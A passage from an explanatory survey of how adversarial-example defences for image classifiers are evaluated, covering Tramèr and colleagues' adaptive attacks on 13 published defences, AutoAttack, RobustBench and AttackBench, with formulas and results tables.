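Each defence had to come from ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS and illustrate a distinct idea. If two seemed likely to fail in the same way, the team took only one. They reported every defence they selected, whatever the outcome. They had source code for all of them and tested each with white-box access, under the kind of threat model its authors had chosen. Before publishing, they contacted all 13 groups of authors. Twelve replied, all confirming the results.

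The team began each attack by reading the paper and the code for reasons why the original test might have failed. They then wrote a loss function that should rise as the attack gets closer to success, chose a method for maximising it and ran the attack. If the attack failed, they used the result to revise their guess about what was wrong with the original test. They kept each attack as close as possible to plain PGD, because every extra part can introduce a mistake and makes a failure harder to explain. They used only existing techniques, such as BPDA and EOT, which the original evaluators had often used badly.

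One common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, explains the problem with a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Changing the 13 to 14 defeats the old method of decryption but makes the cipher no more secure. Similarly, someone can always build a weak defence that stops a particular attack. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, a claim that the benchmark AutoAdvExBench later tested. They noted that AutoAttack had only partly broken two of the four defences that both teams tested.

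The results in the table are accuracies on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity limit of 8/255 (about 0.031), unless otherwise noted in a row.

| Defence | Main idea | Original figure | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Keep only the largest values in each layer | 50.7% | 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd | Detect inputs whose scores shift under noise | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
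| Generative Classifiers | Score each class with a generative model | Not stated in the 2020 study | 1% or less |
| Sparse Fourier Transform (MNIST) | Compress the image first | Over 75% with 55 pixels changed | Median of 14.8 changed pixels needed, against 15 with no defence |
| Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy | Train with a different loss | 24% under the usual attack loss | Under 0.5% |
| Error Correcting Codes | Combine many two-way classifiers | 57% | Under 5% |
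| Ensemble Diversity (limit 0.01) | Combine models trained to differ | 48.4% | 0% |
| EMPIR | Vote among models of different numerical precision | 13.5% at a limit of 0.1 | 1.5% at a limit of 0.031 |
| Temporal Dependency (speech) | Compare transcripts of part and whole | Not stated in the 2020 study | Median change of 46 needed, against 41 with no defence |
| Mixup Inference, with adversarial training | Average over blends with other images | 57% | 43.9% |
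| ME-Net | Delete random pixels and rebuild the image | 40.8% | 13% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training (cheaper variant) | The same | 51.9% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, two versions | Train one detector for each class | 30% and 55% | 11% and 37% |
| Weakness into a Strength | Detect by noise and by distance from the decision boundary | Not stated in the 2020 study | 0% |

EMPIR's figures in the table use different limits, but they still refute the original claim, because an attacker with a limit of 0.1 can make every change that a limit of 0.031 allows. The Sparse Fourier claim was implausible from the start. Earlier work had shown that changing 25 pixels of an MNIST digit is enough to change the label people give it, so a model that still gives the original label after 55 pixels are changed is not necessarily right.

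### An activation that destroys gradients

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) made the network keep only the k largest values in a layer, instead of every positive value, and set the rest to zero. In their most robust version, k is a tenth of the number of units in the layer.

Suppose two units have the values 0.50 and 0.49, and the next layer multiplies them by 4 and −4 and adds the results. An ordinary network outputs 0.04. If a tiny change to the image raises the second value to 0.51, the output falls to −0.04. A network that keeps only the larger value outputs 2.00 before the change and −2.04 after it. The gradient at the starting point doesn't reflect this jump, because it describes only the unit that is larger there. Xiao and colleagues wrote that the purpose of the activation was to destroy the gradients that white-box attacks need.

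They combined the activation with adversarial training and measured 50.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 43.6% for adversarial training with ordinary units. They tested it with PGD, three other gradient attacks and a transfer attack. They also checked for one of the five warning signs, and found that transfer attacks from a separately trained copy did worse than gradient attacks. But the copy was a poor choice for this check, because two networks with the same design can differ a lot internally if they start training from different random weights. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so a transfer attack is unlikely to disprove a claim of 50% accuracy.

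Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 20 to 40. The loss jumped up and down without rising steadily, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the model's scores along a random direction and saw a series of flat steps. This suggested estimating the slope from shifted copies of the image, as Uesato and colleagues had done for other defences. In its usual form, such an estimate is

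$$g(x)=\frac{1}{2N\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\delta_j\big[L(x+\delta_j)-L(x-\delta_j)\big]$$

where each δ is a random shift of the whole image with standard deviation σ, and L is the loss. The team used 20,000 shifted images per step, with σ equal to the perturbation limit, and took 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 0% for the network with ordinary training and to 0.16% for the one with adversarial training.

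This takes about two million evaluations of the network per image, far more than ordinary PGD needs. But a defence that only makes attacks slower has not removed the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues had already argued against threat models that limit the attacker's computing time.

### A detector that looks for unusual scores

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, tried to recognise adversarial examples and reject them. A classifier gives every class a score and answers with the highest. Write z for the scores, y for the class the model chooses and i for any other class. The detector measures how much of y's lead over i disappears when it adds random noise δ to the image:

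$$S_i(x)=\big[z_y(x)-z_i(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[z_y(x+\delta)-z_i(x+\delta)\big]$$

It rejects the image if this loss of lead exceeds a threshold for any i.

Suppose the detector flags an image when noise reduces its lead by more than 2. An ordinary photograph might have a lead of 5.0 that noise reduces to 4.5, so it passes. PGD raises the wrong class's score as far as it can, so its result might have a lead of 20 that noise reduces to 12, and the detector flags it. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change stops just past the decision boundary, with a lead of perhaps 0.1. Noise might turn that lead into a deficit of 3, a loss of 3.1, so the detector flags this image too.

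On the strongest CIFAR-10 network, the detector caught 99.1% of ordinary PGD examples. Roth and colleagues also designed an attack that used knowledge of the defence and averaged over the noise with EOT. Against this attack, detection fell to 71.4%, with 4.5% of clean images rejected by mistake. Averaging made the wrong answer survive noise better, but the attack still gave that answer an abnormally large lead, so noise could still remove much of it.

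A successful adversarial example needs an ordinary lead as well as ordinary resistance to noise. The simplest way to get both is to copy them from an ordinary image. Tramèr and colleagues picked a clean image of another class, x*, and used PGD to make the altered image's scores match it:

$$\min_{x'}\ \|z(x')-z(x^*)\|_2^2$$

This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the adversarial examples. A slower version of the detector, which used ten kinds of noise, caught 10%. When the team averaged the new objective over noise, detection fell to zero, below the false-alarm rate on clean images. Both teams had used EOT, but it worked fully only with the right objective.

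The same trick might fail if the detector were added to an adversarially trained classifier, whose internal values for one image are harder to match to those for another. Tramèr and colleagues did not test that combination.

### ME-Net and adversarial training

In *ME-Net*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) deleted random pixels from each image and rebuilt them from the rest, using a method that favours simple large-scale patterns. This was meant to remove fine-grained adversarial changes. They trained the classifier on rebuilt images, and at test time the model deleted a new random set of pixels.

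Their evaluation was unusually thorough. They used BPDA for the rebuilding step and ran PGD for 1,000 steps. On the same network, the defence combined with adversarial training kept 52.8% accuracy, against 45.0% for adversarial training alone. They also designed two adaptive attacks, which left the combined model with 62.5% and 74.7% accuracy. Both attacks were weaker than the ordinary BPDA attack, so they added no evidence of robustness.

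BPDA deals with a missing gradient, but ME-Net also deletes pixels at random, and the attack did not use EOT. Rerunning the attack from other starting points does not help much, because every run still follows noisy gradients. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 sets of deleted pixels at every step. For a version with a rebuilding method that needs less computation, this lowered accuracy from 35% to 15% with ordinary training and from 50% to 32% with adversarial training. Adversarial training without ME-Net gives the same network more than 40% accuracy under attack, so adding ME-Net made it less robust.

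The team then removed the deletion and rebuilding steps and attacked the normally trained classifier. They could not push its accuracy below 10%, whereas an ordinary network falls to about zero. Training on rebuilt images had therefore made the classifier slightly more robust, while the processing at test time seemed to add almost no robustness.

The team did not test the version of ME-Net that takes the most computation to train, which had scored 52.8%. Adversarial training with that rebuilding method takes around ten years of processor time, and the team could not get a trained copy. They did attack the same version with ordinary training, and its accuracy fell from 40.8% to 13%. The untested version would probably not hold up much better.

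### Losses that do not track success

An attack searches for inputs that increase a loss, so the choice of loss limits how well the attack can work. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. Several of the original evaluations used inconsistent losses, so even a search that found the highest possible loss could miss an adversarial example.

Asymmetrical Adversarial Training shows how this happens. One version has a detector for each class and answers with the class whose detector gives the highest score. The original attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3. A change that adds 4 to both raises the attack's loss from 3 to 7, but the model still gives the correct answer, now by 9 to 7. The improved attack picks a target class t and raises the difference between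 its score h and the best of the others:

$$h_t(x')-\max_{i\ne t}h_i(x')$$

When this difference becomes positive, the model gives the wrong answer. The attack then raises the target's own score so that the model does not reject the image for low confidence. The team repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result, which lowered accuracy from 55% to 37%. They had at first expected this defence to survive. The original attack had no coding errors, and the defence showed no sign of masked gradients.

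A loss can also have too many terms. *Weakness into a Strength* added up four, one to fool the classifier and three to get past two detection tests. One test rejects images whose classification is sensitive to noise, and the other rejects images too far from the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an adversarial example with high confidence, then searched along the straight line between it and the original image for a point that passed both tests. If a point was too far from the boundary, they moved back towards the original, and if it was too sensitive to noise, they moved away. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10, and the detector caught none of the attacks.

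Some evaluations used a reasonable loss function but stopped the attack too early. The evaluation of Ensemble Diversity used several closely related attacks, each run for only ten steps. Tripling PGD's step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, with 250 steps to 10%, and with three attempts per image to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, reduced accuracy to 0%.

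The Error Correcting Codes paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.5, a sign that its attack was failing. At that limit, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, and the one label a model gives that square is correct for only a tenth of CIFAR-10 images. The paper presented its falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, but the attack had failed because the code took logarithms of very small numbers and lost the gradient.

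### Testing the attack before trusting it

When an attack fails, the evaluator needs a way to tell whether the attack was any good. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed planting adversarial examples and checking that the attack finds them. Three of its four authors had also worked on the 2020 study.

For each test image, the evaluator keeps the defended network except its last layer. They draw some random images well inside the perturbation limit and others exactly on its edge, then train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every image on the edge is a known adversarial example for the test image. The evaluator then runs the attack from the paper, which fails the test if it finds an adversarial example for fewer than 95% of test images. The evaluator also tries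 random search, because a test that random search can pass is too easy to be informative.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to 13 defences, six of which were also in the 2020 study, and the original attacks failed it for 11. One defence that nobody had broken before had a reported accuracy of 60.15%, but the original attack on it found planted examples only 4% of the time. After Zimmermann and colleagues corrected a coding error and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found all of them, and the defence's accuracy fell to 1% or less.

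EMPIR's attack passed with a perfect score despite a serious bug. It pushed each image away from the label the model had predicted instead of the correct label. If the model was already wrong, the attack could correct the mistake and raise the measured accuracy. The planted test cannot detect this bug, because its new classifier always labels the original image correctly. Passing the test is a minimum requirement. If an attack fails it, the evidence for the defence is poor, but the defence may still work.

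### Comparing a combination with its parts

Many authors combine a new idea with adversarial training and report that the combination is better than either alone. The re-examinations found the reverse in several cases. An early case, from the 2018 study, was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000.

| Combination | Claimed | After the new attack | Adversarial training alone |
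|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 80% | 30% | about 50% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 50.7% | 0.16% | 43.6% |
| ME-Net, cheaper variant | 51.9% | 32% | over 40% |
| Mixup Inference | 57% | 43.9% | 42.5% |

The figures in the last column come from standard attacks, and a stronger attack might lower them by a few points. That could matter for Mixup Inference, where the two figures are almost equal, but it could not close the gap for k-Winners-Take-All.

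The likely cause is the training. Adversarial training works only if the attack used in training finds changes that fool the model. When the new component masks the gradient, that attack finds mostly harmless changes, and the model learns to resist those. A weak attack therefore produces a less robust model, and then makes that model look more robust than it is when used to evaluate it. An evaluator who finds a better attack should also train the combined model against it before concluding that the idea has no value.

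A sound experiment therefore needs at least four models: an undefended network, one with only the new component, one with only adversarial training, and one with both. All four should share an architecture, data and training budget. The combination is worthwhile only if it beats the better of its two parts. If the component is also active at test time, the evaluator should switch it off and attack the remaining network, as Tramèr and colleagues did with ME-Net.

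ME-Net made the central comparison, between adversarial training alone and adversarial training combined with its defence, but ranked the two in the wrong order for the variant that needs less compute. PGD was close to the best available attack on plain adversarial training, but BPDA without averaging was far from the best attack on the combination. Both scores were therefore upper bounds on robustness, and the combination's was much looser. Each model needs an attack designed for it, and the evaluator should put at least as much effort into attacking the new method as the baseline. In an extreme example from Carlini, defence A scores 90% against a fixed set of old attacks and defence B scores 10% against adaptive ones. These scores don't show that A is 80 points better, yet he found this to be the most common kind of comparison in the literature.

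### Thirteen out of thirteen

Tramèr and colleagues chose their 13 defences to illustrate different ideas and left out near-duplicates, so an idea used in twenty papers counts the same as an idea used in one. The 13 failures therefore do not give a failure rate for the field. If the defences had been drawn at random, 13 failures would imply, with 95% confidence, that at least 79% of similar published defences would fail too. There is little sign that the researchers chose easy targets, and they picked ME-Net partly for its careful evaluation.

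The defences described as "broken" had very different accuracy under attack. Some lost all their accuracy, while Mixup Inference fell to about the accuracy of the adversarially trained model it was built on, and one version of Asymmetrical Adversarial Training kept 37%. The team concluded only that the published tests had failed to support the ideas behind the defences, not that the ideas were worthless.

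The final figures also don't rank the 13 defences, because the team didn't push every attack equally far. They stopped at 43.9% accuracy on Mixup Inference because each run took a lot of computation, and they expected that more attempts would lower it further. On Ensemble Diversity they kept adding attacks until accuracy reached 0%.

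## AutoAttack and RobustBench: one attack suite for every model

Designing a separate attack for each defence takes a lot of expert time, and most new defences never get one from an outside team. Researchers usually test their own defences using PGD with settings they chose themselves, and a poor choice can make a weak model look robust. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which anyone can run on an ordinary classifier without choosing settings. The paper recommends it as the minimum test for a new defence and does not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

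Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, blamed many failures of projected gradient descent (PGD) on its fixed step size and on the cross-entropy loss commonly used with it. Most evaluations also used only PGD and similar attacks, so a defence that happened to obstruct one could obstruct them all.

### Auto-PGD and its step size

Large PGD steps cross the permitted region quickly but overshoot good points, while small steps explore very little of it. Running the attack for longer does not solve this. When Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations, the loss levelled off early except at the smallest step sizes, which gave no better final results. The number of iterations is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

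Auto-PGD starts with a step of twice the perturbation limit, which is enough to take a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other. Each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move. At certain checkpoints, the attack decides whether to halve the step size. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores for a long time at first and adjusts more often later. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

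- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

After halving the step size, the attack resumes from the best image it has found. For example, suppose the limit is 8/255 and the step size is still 16/255 at iteration 41. If only 14 of the 19 steps since iteration 22 raised the loss, the attack halves the step size to 8/255. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

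### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

The usual attack loss, cross-entropy, converts the classifier's scores z into probabilities p and takes minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

where y is the correct class. If the model is almost certain of the correct answer, then 1 − p for that class and the probabilities of all the others are close to zero, so the whole gradient is tiny. In exact arithmetic this would not matter to an l-infinity attack, which uses only the gradient's sign. But computers round very small numbers to zero, and zero has no sign.

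A defender can cause this without changing any of the model's answers. Suppose a model gives three classes the scores 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. The probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the gradient is usable. If the defender multiplies every score by 100, the second class's probability falls to about 10 to the power of −87. The number format that most networks use cannot hold positive values below about 10 to the power of −45, so the computer stores zero for the second and third classes and exactly 1 for the first. Every term of the gradient is then zero, and PGD does not move. The multiplication doesn't change which class has the highest score for any image, so the two models have the same adversarial examples.

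Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss ("logits" is another name for the scores):

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 before the scores are multiplied by 100 and −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100) = −0.5 afterwards. The factor cancels, and so would any constant added to all the scores. The loss stays between −1 and 0 while the model classifies the input correctly and becomes positive only when the model misclassifies it.

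The problem also occurs in published models. On a CIFAR-10 network from the 2019 defence *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, the cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced the network's accuracy only from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%, while the same attack with a version of the DLR loss reduced it to 41.16%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant also made PGD with cross-entropy far more effective.

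To separate the effect of the step-size rule from that of the loss, Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD and six versions of fixed-step PGD on 43 models with l-infinity limits. The table gives average robust accuracy for Auto-PGD and for the fixed-step version that was most often the best.

| Loss | Fixed-step PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Plain difference between the correct score and the best wrong one | 50.42% | 49.46% |
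| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss lowered average accuracy by four to six points, while changing the step-size rule lowered it by one or two. The plain difference did nearly as well as DLR on average, but it was up to 21 points worse on individual models and never more than five points better. Fixed-step PGD beat Auto-PGD mainly on models where the largest step size worked best. Steps that large make PGD resemble a random search, which can help when the gradient is misleading.

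### FAB, Square and the complete suite

The other two attacks work differently from PGD. FAB (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest change to the image that gives a wrong answer. At each iteration it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves towards it. Square Attack uses no gradients. It alters random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that move the model's scores towards a wrong answer.

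AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy, then nine times with a targeted version of the DLR loss, once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. FAB uses the same nine targets. Each of these runs lasts 100 iterations, and Square gets 5,000 queries. If every attack fails on an image, testing that image therefore takes 1,900 gradient-based iterations and 5,000 queries. Once an attack succeeds on an image, the remaining attacks can skip it, so weak models take much less time to test.

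For a target class t, the DLR loss becomes

$$-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\,(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})}$$

The targeted version of Auto-PGD did better than an untargeted version with five restarts on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and ImageNet. The largest difference was 12.5 points. The targeted version of FAB needs much less memory when there are many classes, because it tracks only one boundary at a time.

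### More than 50 published models tested again

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 models without a random component, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The median drop was about four points, but 13 models lost more than ten points and eight lost more than 30. The robust accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero. On the other model, AutoAttack was only 0.03 points weaker than the original paper's attack, which used 180 restarts of 200 iterations each. Some papers had used only part of the test set, so a few of the smallest drops may be due to the choice of images.

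The next table shows the robust accuracy that each attack left on its own.

| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
| Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
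| Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks on any model. The others fell behind by as much as 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square and 89 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Square was the weakest attack on most CIFAR-10 models but usually the strongest on MNIST. It also did best on k-Winners-Take-All, where FAB found no adversarial examples.

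For defences that use randomness, Croce and Hein averaged each gradient over 20 random draws and left out FAB, because its images lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random change can undo the attack. They also tested the adversarially trained version of ME-Net that Tramèr and colleagues had been unable to obtain. On 1,000 images, its accuracy fell from the claimed 52.8% to 26.3%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. The version without adversarial training fell to 18.2%, not far above the 13% that the adaptive attack had left, so the standard attacks exposed most of the weakness without anyone studying the defence.

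### RobustBench

A standard test is more useful when someone runs it on every model and publishes the results together. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard to do this, along with a library of downloadable models. The table lists the leaderboard's four tracks for adversarial attacks, with the number of models and average robust accuracy that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reported.

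| Track | Perturbation limit | Models | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, l-2 | 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 8/255 | 38 | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% |

RobustBench also has tracks for common corruptions, such as noise and blur, which involve no attacker. These tracks use average accuracy over many kinds of corruption instead of worst-case accuracy.

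Authors who want to enter a model must have a public paper describing the method and share the trained weights, privately if they prefer, with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers may temporarily list a model without its weights if the authors have run AutoAttack, but they mark the result as unverified and can remove it later.

RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that make random choices when classifying an image, and models that run an optimisation loop on each image. These match the three causes of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues found in 2018. Croce and colleagues argue that such features usually make attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test works reliably on all of them. They acknowledge that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard and that randomness can sometimes provide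 real robustness. A defence's absence from the leaderboard is therefore not evidence against it.

Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed model. The leaderboard shows the AutoAttack result and, in a separate column, the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved. AutoAttack issues a warning if Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks, which is a sign of masked gradients. Croce and colleagues added this warning after studying k-Winners-Take-All, where Square had lowered accuracy by more than ten points. When they ran Square with 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy on the same network fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

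### The leaders, and gains that disappeared

In April 2026, the top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 l-infinity track had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The model, a large WideResNet-94-16 trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images, comes from the 2024 paper *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The list includes no papers from after 2024. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench's top model had 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy.

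RobustBench ranks MeanSparse second on CIFAR-10, although Bunzel named it the most robust model in July 2026, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Auto-PGD combined with BPDA lowers its robust accuracy to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks models by the lowest known figure.

MeanSparse modifies a trained network by removing small deviations of its internal values from their averages, which also removes the gradient through those deviations. Adding it to the current leader gives the 75.28% model, so the two can be compared directly. The leaderboard has three similar pairs, one of which uses a neural ODE block (a layer defined by a differential equation) instead of MeanSparse.

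| Original model | Robust accuracy of the original | Addition | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | MeanSparse | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | MeanSparse | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | Neural ODE block | 71.28% | 64.20% |

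All four additions appeared to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but under the best known attack every modified model did worse than the original. Two of the differences under the best known attack are only about half a point, so they are weak evidence that MeanSparse does harm, but they show no benefit either. The neural ODE block's apparent improvement disappeared under a simple attack, which ran Auto-PGD on the original network and tested the resulting images on the modified one.

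The automatic warning would not have flagged all of these problems. RobustBench marks the AutoAttack results for the neural ODE model and k-Winners-Take-All as potentially unreliable, but not those for MeanSparse. The warning depends on Square doing better than the gradient attacks, so it isn't triggered when all four attacks do poorly.

### The dispute over a fixed suite

Because AutoAttack is known and fixed, researchers can tune a defence to it, even without meaning to. If a team tries 20 variants of a defence and publishes the one with the highest AutoAttack score, it may be choosing the variant that best obstructs these four attacks. Beating the suite deliberately is also easy. Someone could take a weak model on which FAB and Square already do badly and add a rounding step, which stops Auto-PGD but not an attacker who uses BPDA. RobustBench's rules would exclude this model, but a paper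 could still report its AutoAttack score.

Critics of fixed suites often point to k-Winners-Take-All, which kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack but 0% under the attack by Tramèr and colleagues. These results are not fully comparable because they come from different networks. The lowest known accuracy on the network used in the AutoAttack test is 7.40%, so AutoAttack still overestimated robustness by a wide margin, though by much less than the original paper, which reported 52.4%. Testers also cannot apply the suite directly to defences that detect and reject adversarial examples.

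The case for a fixed suite is mainly practical. An earlier site, RobustML, collected defences and relied on volunteers to attack them, but Croce and colleagues write that volunteers did this too rarely to give an up-to-date picture. The RobustBench home page describes AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as "complementary" and invites people to submit better attacks.

For networks that classify images in the ordinary way, AutoAttack seems quite accurate. On 94 of the 98 models in the CIFAR-10 l-infinity track, no known attack brings accuracy more than 0.4 points below AutoAttack's figure, though perhaps nobody has tried very hard to break many of them. Proofs give firmer evidence in two cases. Croce and Hein measured 93.96% on an MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, so no future attack can lower their figure by more than 0.64 points. A CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench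 has 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and a proven minimum of 32.24%. The developers trained both networks to make such proofs possible, so AutoAttack's error may be larger on other networks.

All four exceptions in the CIFAR-10 track changed how the network processes an image, not just its training. A high AutoAttack score is therefore much better evidence for a new training method than for a new component that stays active at test time. Such a component should also be tested with an adaptive attack.

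A shared test also lets readers see progress over time. The network of Mądry and colleagues keeps 44.04% accuracy on the track where the leader keeps 73.71%. The leader is also a much larger network trained on far more data, so better training methods account for only part of the difference.

### AttackBench and equal attack budgets

Researchers who run an attack with the same name may be running different code, because several public libraries have their own versions of the well-known attacks, with different default settings. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, including undefended ones. The implementations came from six libraries and from the original authors' code.

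Each attack could use at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the answer, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. Limiting the number of iterations would have been less fair, because some attacks restart several times or search for good settings along the way, and the iteration count leaves out these extra passes. The benchmark stops an attack that reaches the limit and keeps the best adversarial example found so far, whereas many implementations return the last image they tried, even if an earlier one was better.

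The ranking is based on how small the successful changes are. For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest change found by any of the attacks as the best known result. They then plot robust accuracy against the perturbation limit for each attack and measure the area under the curve. A smaller area means that the attack fools the model with smaller changes. The score, called local optimality, is

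$$\xi=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A^*}$$

where ρ is clean accuracy, ε₀ is the limit at which the best known results leave no image correct, A is the area for the attack being scored and A* is the area for the best known results. An attack that matches the best known result on every image scores 1, and an attack that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0.

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and the smallest known changes that fool it have sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4. Then ρ is 1 and ε₀ is 4. The area under the curve equals the average size of the changes, so A* is 2.5. Another attack needs changes of 2, 2, 4 and 6. The 6 exceeds ε₀ and counts as 4, so A is 3. The attack scores (4 − 3)/(4 − 2.5), or about 0.67. Averaging this score over all the models gives the attack's global optimality, which the benchmark reports as a percentage.

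Under the l-infinity distance, the two versions of Auto-PGD came first on CIFAR-10, with 97.6% and 97.5%, while FGSM scored 62.9%. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, which supports the idea behind Auto-PGD. No attack reached 100%, so combining several attacks finds smaller changes than any one alone. Some slightly weaker attacks were much faster. On ImageNet with the l-1 distance, PDPGD took about a third of the time Auto-PGD did and scored 97.3%, compared with Auto-PGD's 98%.

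The differences between implementations were sometimes larger than those between attacks. The table compares versions of Auto-PGD from its original code and two libraries, AdvLib and ART.

| Data and distance | Better implementation | Worse implementation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-1 | Original code, 90.9% | ART, 25.6% |
| ImageNet, l-2 | AdvLib, 95.9% | Original code, 36.2% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | AdvLib, 97.0% | Original code, 39.1% |

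Cinà and colleagues traced the first gap to the number of random starts. ART uses five by default and the original code uses one, so ART's version ran out of passes before it had searched for small changes, and it might do much better with a larger budget. On ImageNet, the original code used cross-entropy and AdvLib used the DLR loss. This fits the earlier findings about the two losses, but the team did not report a test that changed only the loss, which would show whether it caused the whole gap. They also found programming errors in several libraries, and some of these errors made attacks crash.

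A paper that tests a defence with Auto-PGD should therefore name the library, its version, the loss and the number of restarts. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advise testers to check an implementation carefully before relying on it.

The ranking compares each attack with the best known results, which come from the same collection of attacks, so an attack can score close to 100% on a model whose weaknesses they all miss. The benchmark also leaves out gradient-free attacks such as Square, which was the most effective part of AutoAttack on k-Winners-Take-All.

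An equal budget is fair for comparing attacks but can mislead when comparing defences. The attack that broke k-Winners-Take-All evaluated 20,000 shifted copies of the image at every step, so it could not have completed even one step within AttackBench's 2,000 passes. A tester comparing defences should increase the budget on each model until the model's accuracy stops falling, and report how much computation that took.

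## Adversarial training: separating a new method from its training recipe

Adversarial training has held up better than other kinds of defence, so many researchers now try to improve it instead of replacing it. Typically, they change the training loss, train a network and report a robust accuracy a few points above an earlier figure. This comparison can mislead even if the attack is sound, because the two networks usually differ in other ways too. For example, TRADES, the best-known variant, at first appeared to beat plain adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, by about ten points. That lead disappeared in one re-examination and was one or two points in later ones.

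### TRADES and its ten-point lead

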